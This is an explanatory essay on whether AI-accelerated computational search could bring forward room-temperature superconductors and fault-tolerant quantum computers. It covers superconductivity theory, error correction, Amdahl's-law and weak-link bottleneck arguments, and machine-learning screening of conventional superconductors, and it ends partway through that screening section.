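# Whether AI-Accelerated Search Can Bring Forward Quantum Computers and Room-Temperature Superconductors

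## What is being forecast, and the physics behind it

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance when it is cold enough. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of physical systems, such as single atoms or very cold circuits, and for some problems it should need far fewer steps than any ordinary computer. Physicists have long wanted a superconductor that works at room temperature and a quantum computer large and reliable enough to be useful, but they have neither yet. Some forecasters argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring both forward by years, because it can search the possibilities allowed by known physical theories much faster than people can. Some researchers in the field share this hope. greentech.at's *In Search of the Room Temperature Superconductor* cites a co-author of a 2026 research roadmap as saying that machine learning, combined with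 precise calculation, makes the search through possible materials far more efficient. Chu (2026), in *The creation and Retention at ambient of the metastable superconducting state*, ends with the hope that AI "will help shorten the journey".

The time AI saves is the date on which researchers would have reached a milestone without AI, minus the date on which they reach it with AI. If a laboratory makes a room-temperature superconductor in 2036 and would otherwise have made it in 2044, AI has saved eight years. Nobody can observe the later date, so any figure for time saved depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A forecaster has to build that estimate from past rates of progress, from how long particular steps took before and after AI tools arrived, or from expert judgement.

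That imagined world still has fast computers and clever programs. In 2012 a group led by the physicist Yanming Ma predicted that a compound of calcium and hydrogen would superconduct at a high temperature (Scientific American, *New Clues in the Hunt for a Room-Temperature Superconductor*). The group used a structure-search program, which rearranges simulated atoms until it finds a stable crystal. The roadmap *The path to room-temperature superconductivity* (Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues, 2026) lists the main families of such programs as methods that use no machine learning. A forecaster who credits AI with everything computers contribute will overstate the time AI saves.

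### Demonstration, confirmation and use

How much time is saved also depends on which milestone the forecaster means. For a superconductor, the first demonstration comes when one laboratory measures a material superconducting at about 295 K (22°C) and ambient (ordinary atmospheric) pressure. Independent confirmation comes when other laboratories make the material and get the same result. Practical use comes when somebody can buy a cable, magnet or device made from it.

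Confirmation needs its own date because first reports in this field have a poor record. In late July 2023 a start-up in Seoul claimed that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure. The University of Illinois (2023) reported the following month that dozens of attempts to replicate the result had left many specialists confident that LK-99 is not a superconductor. The Korean team had seen the resistivity fall tenfold at 104.8 °C. Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023) reports that the chemist Prashant Jain immediately recognised this as the temperature at which copper sulphide, a by-product of the synthesis, changes its crystal structure. A 2023 claim by the physicist Ranga Dias and colleagues failed for a different reason. Science News reports that eight of the paper's eleven coauthors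 asked for its retraction, saying that it misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing. Nature had already retracted an earlier room-temperature claim from Dias in 2022, and he denies misconduct.

Researchers keep reporting signs of room-temperature superconductivity. Bondarenko, Prokhorov and colleagues (2026), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity of the Fe-Se-H compound*, report superconductivity at 295 K and normal pressure in iron selenide loaded with hydrogen, based on how a powder absorbs microwaves in a magnetic field. *Wrinkles and Magnetic Flux Trapping in Graphite Nanoflakes* (2026) reports trapped magnetic flux in graphite powder up to 390 K and infers possible superconductivity in small wrinkled regions. Both papers claim a first demonstration from indirect magnetic evidence. Until other groups confirm one of them, physicists know of no material that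 superconducts at room temperature and ambient pressure.

Confirmation can also be partial. Eremets (2024), in *The current status and future development of high-temperature conventional superconductivity*, calls the evidence for superconductivity in hydrogen-rich compounds under extreme pressure robust and reproducible. *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* (2026) reports that independent groups have replicated some of the transitions, but that most groups find different transition temperatures for the same composition. Researchers attribute these differences to varying crystal phases or hydrogen content. The review also describes an experiment on hydrogen sulphide, at pressures up to 192 gigapascals, that showed no high-temperature transition.

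In *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026), the materials scientist Zi-Kui Liu says a useful material must be stable at or near ambient pressure, carry large currents, tolerate strong magnetic fields, survive mechanical handling, and be cheap enough to manufacture at scale. Zi-Kui Liu knows of no material that meets all these requirements and also has a high operating temperature. The gap between discovery and use can be very long. In 1987, Chu's group found a superconductor that works in liquid nitrogen, but Hanyu Liu, a physicist Lee also consulted, still described the wider use of nitrogen-cooled superconductors in power grids as something to come in 2026.

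Small quantum computers already exist, and customers can rent time on them. The forecast here is for a fault-tolerant quantum computer of useful size, which corrects its errors fast enough to run long calculations reliably. The first demonstration would be one such machine finishing a calculation that somebody wants and that no ordinary computer can do. Some results are easier to confirm than others. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but confirming the computed energy of an unfamiliar molecule may require a second quantum computer or a laboratory measurement. The machine reaches practical use when its answers are worth more than they cost to produce.

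### How superconductors work

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, when the resistance of a mercury wire vanished at 4.2 K. *The preface* (Zhang, Mao and Xie, 2024) defines a superconductor as a material that has no electrical resistance and also expels magnetic fields, which is known as the Meissner effect. Experimenters want to see the Meissner effect because a short circuit between electrodes can imitate zero resistance. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports superconductivity at the highest temperature yet reported for a hydrogen compound under pressure, but the samples were 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small to give a usable magnetic signal. The team showed instead that an applied magnetic field lowers the transition temperature, as it should in a superconductor.

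In an ordinary metal, electrons lose energy when they scatter off defects and off the vibrations of the crystal. In a superconductor, they form Cooper pairs. In the simplest superconductors, according to Scientific American, a passing electron draws the positively charged atoms of the crystal slightly together, and the concentrated positive charge pulls a second electron along behind the first. The pairs overlap and move in step as a single wave, which the crystal cannot scatter. Heat breaks the pairs and disrupts their shared motion, so the material carries current without resistance only below a critical temperature, written Tc.

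John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and John Robert Schrieffer published the theory of this process in 1957, and physicists call it BCS theory after them. In its simplest form it gives

Tc = 1.14 θ × exp(−1/NV)

where θ is a temperature that expresses how fast the crystal vibrates, N counts the electron states available for pairing, and V is the strength of the attraction. Take θ = 400 K and NV = 0.3, and Tc comes out at 16 K. Doubling θ doubles that. Raising NV only from 0.3 to 0.4 takes it to 37 K, because NV sits inside the exponential. The formula holds only for weak attraction, and physicists use refinements of it for stronger cases, but it shows what to look for: atoms that vibrate fast, and electrons that respond strongly to the vibrations. Hydrogen, the lightest atom, vibrates fastest, and in 1968 Neil Ashcroft predicted that hydrogen squeezed into a metal would superconduct at high temperature.

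In conventional superconductors, electrons pair through crystal vibrations, and physicists can calculate the materials' properties with existing theory. In unconventional superconductors, electrons pair by some other mechanism. The best known are the cuprates, layered ceramics containing copper and oxygen, in which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity in 1986. Many experts think that the electrons in cuprates pair through direct interactions with one another, but the details are disputed, and Prasankumar and colleagues write that there is no widely accepted theory of unconventional superconductors.

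Pressure is needed because of the hydrogen. Turning pure hydrogen into a metal may take more than 500 gigapascals (GPa), where one gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres. In a hydride, a compound of hydrogen with another element, the other atoms provide part of the compression chemically, and *Ternary superconducting hydrides stabilized via Th and Ce elements at mild pressures* gives this as the reason hydrides become metallic at lower pressures than hydrogen does. Researchers supply the rest with a diamond anvil cell, which presses a speck of material between the tips of two diamonds. Prasankumar and colleagues point out that the pressure matters only because it holds the atoms in an arrangement with a high critical temperature, so an equally good arrangement that survived at ambient pressure would work as well.

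No one knows whether such an arrangement exists. Prasankumar and colleagues argue that no physical law forbids superconductivity at room temperature, and cite work that puts the upper bound set by fundamental constants near 1,000 K. Intellectual Ventures, an investment firm with patent applications in the area, paid for their work, so it is likely to be somewhat optimistic. But physicists elsewhere have taken a similar view. Igor Mazin of the US Naval Research Laboratory told Scientific American that conventional superconductors face no fundamental limit, only "a sort of statistical limit", because suitable crystals are rare.

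### The record temperatures

A critical temperature means little without its pressure, so the table gives both. Most of the figures come from the history in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). *Ternary superconducting hydrides stabilized via Th and Ce elements at mild pressures* supplies the hydrogen sulphide entry and the lower figures for lanthanum hydride. Magnesium diboride is included as the benchmark for conventional superconductors at ambient pressure, although it never held the overall record. *High-pressure phase stability and superconductivity in La-Zr-H hydrides* (2026) cites the paper that announced its critical temperature of 39 K.

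| Material | Kind | Year | Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Conventional | 1911 | 4.2 K | Ambient |
| Niobium-germanium (Nb3Ge) | Conventional | 1974 | 23.2 K | Ambient |
| Yttrium cuprate (YBCO) | Unconventional | 1987 | 93 K | Ambient |
| Mercury cuprate (Hg1223) | Unconventional | 1993 | 133 K | Ambient |
| Mercury cuprate (Hg1223) | Unconventional | 1994 | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| Magnesium diboride (MgB2) | Conventional | 2001 | 39 K | Ambient |
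| Hydrogen sulphide (H3S) | Conventional | 2015 | 203 K | 155 GPa |
| Lanthanum hydride (LaH10) | Conventional | 2019 | 250–260 K | 170–190 GPa |

The materials whose superconductivity theory can calculate reach 250 K only at pressures approaching two million atmospheres. Some hydrides superconduct at lower pressures, and Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* mentions cerium hydrides at about 80 GPa (800,000 atmospheres). At ambient pressure, the materials that superconduct at the highest temperatures are cuprates, for which there is no agreed theory. Their record of 133 K stood from 1993 until 2026, when Deng and colleagues reached 151 K in a state that degrades on warming. Small differences between published figures are normal, partly because some groups report the temperature at which resistance starts to drop and others the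 temperature at which it reaches zero.

### Qubits, errors and logical qubits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit is a physical system with two states that can also be in a combination of them, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b are amplitudes, and their squared sizes give the chances of reading 0 or 1 when someone measures the qubit. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, or about a thousand trillion for 50 qubits, but measuring those 50 qubits yields only 50 ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and people know how to do this for only some problems, including factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

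Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms and other systems, and all of them are prone to errors. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals can flip a qubit from 0 to 1 or disturb the relation between its amplitudes. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a respectable rate for real hardware, a calculation of 1,000 operations has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error, and a calculation of 10,000 operations has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The calculations people want quantum computers for take millions or billions of operations.

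Error-correcting codes are the remedy, and a code for ordinary bits shows the principle. It stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two copies flip, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million, roughly 300 times lower than the error probability of a single copy.

A quantum computer cannot protect information by keeping spare copies, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. Quantum codes instead spread the information in one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, across many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures whether neighbouring physical qubits agree, which reveals errors without revealing the information. A program on an ordinary computer, called the decoder,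 uses these checks to infer which errors have occurred. It must work quickly because a superconducting machine produces a new round of checks about every microsecond, and a decoder that falls behind delays the calculation.

The best-studied design, the surface code, lays the qubits out on a square grid. By a common rule of thumb, its logical error rate per round is 0.1 × (p/0.01)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and d is the width of the grid, which takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. With p = 0.001, a grid of width 11 uses 241 physical qubits and fails about once in ten million rounds. A grid of width 21 uses 881 and fails about once in a trillion rounds, so a thousand logical qubits of this size would take nearly 900,000 physical ones. If p is above the threshold of roughly 1 percent, a larger grid raises the logical error rate. Experiments on small devices have already shown the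 logical error rate falling as the grid grows.

Many quantum computers use superconducting circuits, but these would still need refrigeration if they were made from a room-temperature superconductor. A typical circuit works at a frequency near 5 gigahertz, and the energy of one quantum at that frequency equals the thermal energy at about a quarter of a kelvin. At much higher temperatures, heat would scramble the qubit, whatever the material's critical temperature.

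### What "known theory" means for each

Quantum mechanics governs both the electrons in a crystal and the qubits in a computer, and neither room-temperature superconductors nor quantum computers seem to need a new law of nature.

For superconductors, the difficulty is solving the equations. The quantum state of N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so recording the state of ten electrons at just ten points along each coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers. Physicists avoid this problem by using density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing a material's electronic structure and energy, which works with the density of electrons in three-dimensional space. DFT works well for many conventional superconductors but poorly for materials whose electrons repel one another strongly. For example, its simpler versions predict that the parent compounds of the cuprates are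 metals, when they are insulators. A computer search has the same limits, because it can only rank materials by properties that someone can calculate or has measured.

Researchers usually search by screening, which passes many candidates through successive filters and leaves a few worth testing. Since DFT is slow, they often train a machine-learning model, called a surrogate model, to reproduce its output much faster. One common filter is energy above the hull, which measures how much less stable a compound is than the most stable competing mixture of phases. A high value suggests that the compound will be hard to make, but a value above zero does not rule it out. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite at ambient pressure but lasts indefinitely. Prasankumar and colleagues complain that many predictions check only whether a crystal would hold together if slightly disturbed,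 and not whether something more stable would form in its place. Laboratory tests determine whether a candidate has the property sought, and the share of tested candidates that have it is the hit rate.

The theory is much better developed for quantum computers. Theorists can state how low the physical error rate must be, how many qubits a given error-correcting code needs and how fast the decoder must run. The difficulty is building hardware with hundreds of thousands of qubits that all stay below the error threshold while wires or lasers control each of them. Lee describes noise and error correction as still a major hurdle. A better code or a shorter algorithm reduces the number of physical qubits required, and people or AI systems can look for both on an ordinary computer, but engineers must still make, cool and connect the remaining qubits.

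## The argument that faster search brings discoveries forward

Before chatbots made AI famous, economists were already describing invention as a search that AI could improve. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, treated the development of drugs and materials as a costly search, in several stages, through a vast range of possible combinations. Applied to quantum computers and superconductors, this reasoning gives an argument with four premises:

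1. The answer, whether a crystal or the design of a machine, lies among possibilities that known theory describes.
2. A computer can judge these possibilities cheaply, and well enough to pick out the good ones.
3. Searching takes up a large part of the time that researchers still need.
4. Laboratories and factories can make and test what the search turns up.

If all four conditions are true, an AI system that searches much faster will bring the milestone forward by years. A technology that meets only three may gain very little.

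### What a computer can search

In a Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, named three conditions for problems that AI can solve by searching: a huge space of combinations, a clear score to maximise or minimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss how AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, met these conditions. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try one by one. After learning from about 150,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, AlphaFold had to consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Within a year DeepMind had predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins.

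Hassabis counts materials design among the problems with the same features. In an interview with Hannah Fry, *The future of intelligence*, he said he would "love to do a room temperature superconductor" and thought it was "on the cards". He also included new materials in the "golden era of discovery" he described to Fortune (2026).

The search space for superconductors is huge. There are 82,160 ways to choose three elements from 80, and each choice allows many proportions and arrangements of the atoms. The score has to include estimated stability as well as critical temperature, because a program that maximises critical temperature alone will favour crystals that exist only under enormous pressure or that nobody can make. An adequate simulator exists only for conventional superconductors.

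Where there is no simulator, a program can still learn from measurements, as AlphaFold did. But all proteins are chains built from the same small set of amino acids, and a protein outside AlphaFold's training data usually has much in common with the proteins in it. The next family of superconductors may have little in common with the known ones. A program trained on every superconductor measured by 1986, most of them metals and alloys, would have been unlikely to pick out a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. AlphaFold is therefore a better precedent for the search for conventional superconductors than for new unconventional ones.

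Parts of quantum computing fit Hassabis's conditions much more closely. Theorists can simulate the errors in a proposed error-correcting code on an ordinary computer and score it by how many physical qubits it needs to reach a given logical error rate.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that even a more intelligent searcher would sometimes fail without a simulator or data. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The cuprates are a more hopeful case because physicists already have forty years of measurements, which an AI system might help to explain. But that explanation would be a contribution to theory, and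 nobody can estimate its date from how fast a computer checks candidates.

### How much of the delay is search

Suppose that a share f of a project consists of work that AI makes s times faster, and that everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. In an invented example, a 20-year project spends 30 percent of its time, or six years, on search and the other 14 years on making, measuring and building. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, the six years shrink to about three weeks, and the project takes 14.06 years. Even faster search could not bring the total below 14 years. Doubling the speed of the other work instead would cut it to 13 years.

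| Share of a 20-year project that is search | Duration if search is 100 times faster | Shortest possible duration | Speed-up at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.06 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
| 60% | 8.12 years | 8 years | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.18 years | 2 years | 9.2 |

For a forecast, f has to be search's share of the remaining work. If engineers had finished their six years of searching before the AI tools arrived, faster search would not shorten the remaining fourteen years. This matters more for quantum computers, where several companies have already chosen their type of qubit and error-correcting code, than for room-temperature superconductors, where nobody has found the material.

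The share also varies widely between fields. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, and so considers a tenfold acceleration plausible there. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, similarly distinguishes software, which a program can write, test and revise thousands of times without touching the physical world, from products such as new drugs and chips, which need physical tests. An error-correcting code resembles software by that standard, but a superconductor or a quantum processor would need physical tests, as a drug does.

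### A century of progress in a decade

The most ambitious predictions are about research in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less. Forethought, which published their work, considers this likely "even under conservative assumptions" and points out that the cognitive labour available from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. According to the formula, AI would have to accelerate at least 90 percent of the work, or about 91 percent if it made that work 100 times faster.

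A faster search program could not do this alone, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that it could. According to a summary posted on the EA Forum, their conclusion holds even if AI systems do not improve themselves and even if computing power stops growing, but only once AI "meaningfully substitutes for human researchers". Even then, twenty times as much thinking each year does not mean twenty times as many furnaces or refrigerators, so their case depends on how much of research is thinking and how far thinking can replace the rest.

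Amodei makes a similar assumption and is more explicit about the limits. He imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats this definition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He guesses that such a system could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The AI he describes would do nearly everything a biologist does, not just analyse data. It would also invent methods of measurement and tell people or robots which experiments to run.

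Amodei argues that more intelligence would greatly speed up discovery. He observes that a few researchers make most of the important discoveries in biology, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Similarly, chemists had known about magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody reported that it superconducts until 2001. A fast, systematic search is good at catching such oversights, though one example cannot show how many are left.

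Amodei then lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from people and their institutions, and the laws of physics. He names hardware and materials science among the fields where experiments take time that may be irreducible. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign hardware a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. His estimate rests on the history of biology and his own experience as a biologist. The essay does not argue that the same tenfold figure applies to superconductors or quantum computers, so a forecaster who uses it for them needs a separate argument.

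### Weak links

Amdahl's law accounts for the share of work that AI accelerates and how much faster AI does it. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field of research also depends on the strength of the field's bottlenecks. Economists express this strength with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an unlimited supply of some tasks leaves total output limited by the scarce ones, which economists call weak links.

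Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share f of total cost, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. If we treat the 30 percent share of time as a share of cost, infinitely fast search again shortens the 20-year project to 14 years. The project would take about 17 years at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, and about 7 at σ = 0.75. The value of σ is low when each stage of research needs a fixed amount of every other stage, so that extra candidates wait for the furnace, and high when calculation can replace experiments. The project's length therefore depends more on σ than on whether AI makes search a hundred or a million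 times faster.

Jones and Tonetti's results for the economy are modest for the same reason. They calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of the economy would raise output by only 18 percent. Growth explodes in their model only when machines take over the last weak links. That could happen before 2060 if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, but growth would reach only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if they improved as they have in American business generally. These projections aren't forecasts about physics laboratories, but they show how strongly growth depends on when machines take over the slowest tasks.

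Critics of the model concentrate on that timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, based on the expectation that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. There is also some doubt about which tasks are the weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, remarks that computers invert matrices quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. But choosing a hypothesis is intellectual work, which Amodei expects AI to take over, so physical tasks such as growing a crystal or cooling a processor are better candidates for a lasting weak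 link.

### Better selection means fewer experiments

Amdahl's law can also understate the gain, because it takes the amount of laboratory work as fixed. A good search reduces that amount by ruling out samples before the laboratory makes them. Hassabis has this in mind when he describes a simulated cell that biologists could explore, using the real laboratory only to check the results.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a laboratory makes and tests 50 samples a year, and that one candidate in 5,000 has the desired property. Finding one will take 100 years on average. If a computer search raises the hit rate to one in 500, the average wait falls to 10 years, even though the laboratory still tests only 50 samples a year. The chance of success within the first ten years rises from about 10 percent to 63 percent. An estimate based on Amdahl's law would leave out nearly all of this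 gain, because almost all of the 100 years was laboratory work.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, analyse this effect in a formal model. They compare AI predictions with the traditional way of choosing what to test, which relies on theory or intuition, and describe the conditions under which AI makes success likelier and the search shorter. This is the right comparison for estimating time saved, because a laboratory without AI would not pick samples at random. If experienced chemists already succeed once in 1,000 attempts, an AI-generated list with a hit rate of one in 500 shortens the average wait from 20 years to 10. If random choice would have taken 100 years, a forecaster who used it as the baseline would have estimated a saving of 90 years instead of 10.

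A filter can also raise the hit rate while discarding most of the good candidates. If 200 of a million candidates have the right property, the hit rate without a filter is one in 5,000. A filter that keeps 10,000 candidates, including 20 of the good ones, raises the hit rate tenfold, to one in 500, but discards 90 percent of the good ones. This does little harm if the laboratory needs only one of the 200. If only one candidate in the million were good, the same filter would probably discard it, and the laboratory would test all 10,000 remaining candidates without finding it. Room-temperature superconductors may be closer to the second case, if suitable crystals are as rare as Mazin suggests.

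If the searched space contains no answer, searching it faster won't produce a discovery. A forecaster who gives even odds that some conventional superconductor can work at room temperature and ambient pressure therefore has to halve the 63 percent chance of success within ten years, to about 32 percent. A fast, reliable search of an empty space can still help researchers give up sooner and look elsewhere, but reliability matters as much as speed, because a search based on a poor approximation may lead them to abandon a space that does contain the answer.

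### Whether laboratories and factories can keep up

Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from better predictions may not appear without significant investment in testing. If a program proposes 10,000 good candidates, a laboratory that tests 50 a year will need 200 years to test them all. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists other sources of delay: experiments fail and need repeating, special instruments take time to arrive, shared facilities have waiting lists, and scientists need years of training to become independent. Blekhman writes mainly about biology, and some of the delays he describes, such as approval for research on people and animals, hardly affect physicists. But physicists also have to repeat failed experiments and wait for instruments.

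The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the case in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on what AI can achieve lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. In a set of slides, Narayanan divides the path of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, each with its own speed limits, and cites self-driving cars, which took decades. In *Could AI slow science?*, he and Kapoor respond to the prediction of a century of progress in a decade and question the common view that AI will greatly speed up science as it enters every part of the work. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also responds to Amodei, arguing that new ideas will still meet barriers when people try to use them.

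Much of this concerns adoption, so it is more relevant to practical use than to a first demonstration. One laboratory can show that a material superconducts at room temperature without any electricity company changing its cables. But even the first demonstration of a fault-tolerant quantum computer requires a large and complicated machine, and its builders need suppliers, factories and trained engineers to make it.

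Amodei agrees that such limits slow progress at first but expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by designing new instruments or new kinds of experiment. A reader replying to his essay on LessWrong goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. That is a reasonable question about the distant future, but anyone forecasting how many years AI will save has to name a specific workaround and estimate how long it would take to build.

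How much time faster search saves depends heavily on whether the experiments can run side by side. Ten laboratories that each test 50 unrelated crystals a year can test 500 in one year, which would take a single laboratory ten years. Engineers improving a quantum processor cannot divide the work this way when each version depends on what they learned from the one before. If they need ten versions, and each takes eight months to design, make and measure, the work takes 80 months, however many ideas an AI system offers at each step. AI can still help by extracting more information from each round of measurements, as Amodei suggests in a footnote. If this lets the engineers reach the same design in five versions, they finish in 40 months.

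## Computer screening of superconductors that existing theory can describe

Physicists can calculate the critical temperature of a conventional superconductor from the positions of the atoms in its crystal. One step of the calculation is slow, but machine learning can largely replace it, which lets researchers check millions of crystals instead of thousands.

### From a crystal to a critical temperature

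The calculation starts from the crystal structure, which specifies the elements in the compound and the position of each atom in the unit cell, the block that repeats throughout the crystal. A DFT program moves the atoms until the forces on them vanish, then computes the energies the electrons can have. Electrons fill these energies from the lowest up to the Fermi level, and only those close to that level can form Cooper pairs. A compound with no electron states at the Fermi level is not a metal and is excluded from the search.

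The program next computes the crystal's vibrations, called phonons, from the forces that pull slightly displaced atoms back into place. Light atoms and stiff bonds give high frequencies. Physicists often state these frequencies in kelvin, as the energy of one quantum of vibration divided by Boltzmann's constant, which makes them easy to compare with a critical temperature. If a small displacement lowers the energy, the atoms will not return, and the crystal is dynamically unstable.

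The third step is to compute how strongly each vibration scatters the electrons near the Fermi level. The result is the Eliashberg spectral function, α²F(ω), which gives the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations at each frequency ω. This step takes the most computing time. For compounds with five atoms in the unit cell, *Predicted high-Tc superconductivity above 130 K in metastable cubic MH4 compounds* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 13,824 electron momenta and 216 combinations of wavelength and direction for the vibrations, each with 15 independent patterns of motion. Symmetry removes many duplicates, but the computing time rises steeply as the unit cell grows.

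Two numbers summarise the spectral function. The coupling strength λ is

λ = 2 ∫ [α²F(ω)/ω] dω

and the average frequency ω_log is

ω_log = exp( (2/λ) ∫ ln(ω) [α²F(ω)/ω] dω )

Dividing by ω gives slow vibrations more weight in λ. The average in ω_log weights each vibration by its contribution to λ, so a fast vibration that hardly affects the electrons hardly raises it. The critical temperature then follows from a formula that William McMillan published in 1968, here in its modern form:

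Tc = (ω_log/1.20) × exp[ −1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ)) ]

The last symbol, μ*, stands for the repulsion between electrons, which works against pairing. Researchers usually assume a value near 0.1 instead of calculating it.

*Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc* (Semenok, Altshuler and Yuzbashyan, 2024) lists values of λ and ω_log for many known superconductors. For niobium, ω_log is 163 K and estimates of λ run from 0.82 to 1.05. With μ* = 0.1, the formula gives a critical temperature between 8 and 12 K, and the measured value is 9.2 K. The list also shows how much the critical temperature depends on the frequency. Amorphous lead and lanthanum hydride at 214 gigapascals both have a λ of about 2, but ω_log is 35 K in the lead and 1,340 K in the hydride. The lead superconducts below 7.2 K and the hydride below 245 K.

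McMillan's formula is reliable only up to a λ of about 1.5. For lanthanum hydride it gives 197 K, well below the measured 245 K. Philip Allen and Robert Dynes later added two correction factors for strong coupling, and many screens use their version. Researchers who want a more accurate value solve the full Eliashberg equations numerically.

The result also depends on the assumed repulsion. When Li and colleagues raised μ* from 0.10 to 0.15 for a platinum hydride, the Allen–Dynes result fell from 75 K to 43 K. Published predictions for one compound can therefore disagree. For the hydride LiMgZr2H12 at ambient pressure, *Design of a 60.8 K superconducting hydride LiMgZr2H12 at ambient pressure* (2026) predicts 60.8 K, while *Ambient and Pressure Dependent Superconductivity with Hydrogen Storage Potential in Quaternary Hydride* (2026) predicts 72.8 K. Such calculations can distinguish a 10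 K superconductor from a 100 K one, which is enough for a first screen. The review *Room Temperature Superconductivity* (2022) calls them reliable for a given stable crystal, but treats predicting which new crystals will be stable as a separate problem.

### Replacing the expensive step

Searching by experiment alone had been slow. Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques (2023), in *Sampling the Whole Materials Space for Conventional Superconducting Materials*, describe a search that included a four-year project financed by the Japanese government. It found about 100 new superconductors, mostly iron-based or similar, but the vast majority of the compounds tested did not superconduct. Most early computer searches covered a single family of crystals, such as 400 antiperovskites or 1,000 Heusler compounds.

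Cerqueira and colleagues computed the electron–phonon coupling of 6,912 dynamically stable compounds with many different structures. They trained a machine-learning model on the results and used it to estimate Tc for 191,528 metals in a database. They then ran the full calculation on compounds that the model predicted would have a Tc above 5 K, and found 545 with a computed Tc above 10 K. Across the three groups of metals they screened, 40 to 76 percent of the stable compounds they checked had a computed Tc above 5 K, compared with about 10 percent of the training set.

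Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, used the same 7,000 or so calculations to train BEE-NET, a surrogate model for the computationally intensive step. BEE-NET is a set of neural networks that represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. It predicts the whole spectral function, from which λ, ω_log and Tc follow. The team trained it on 80 percent of the compounds and tested it on the rest. The best version, which also takes a rough calculation of the vibrations as input, had a mean error of 0.87 K in Tc. The best version without that input had a mean error of 1.20 K.

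These errors are measured against the DFT-based result, not experiment, so BEE-NET inherits any mistake in the original calculations. The average Tc in the dataset is also only 2.4 K. An error of 0.87 K is small enough to sort compounds into those above and below 5 K, but it is little guide to how well the model would predict the Tc of a 100 K superconductor, because the training data included hardly any.

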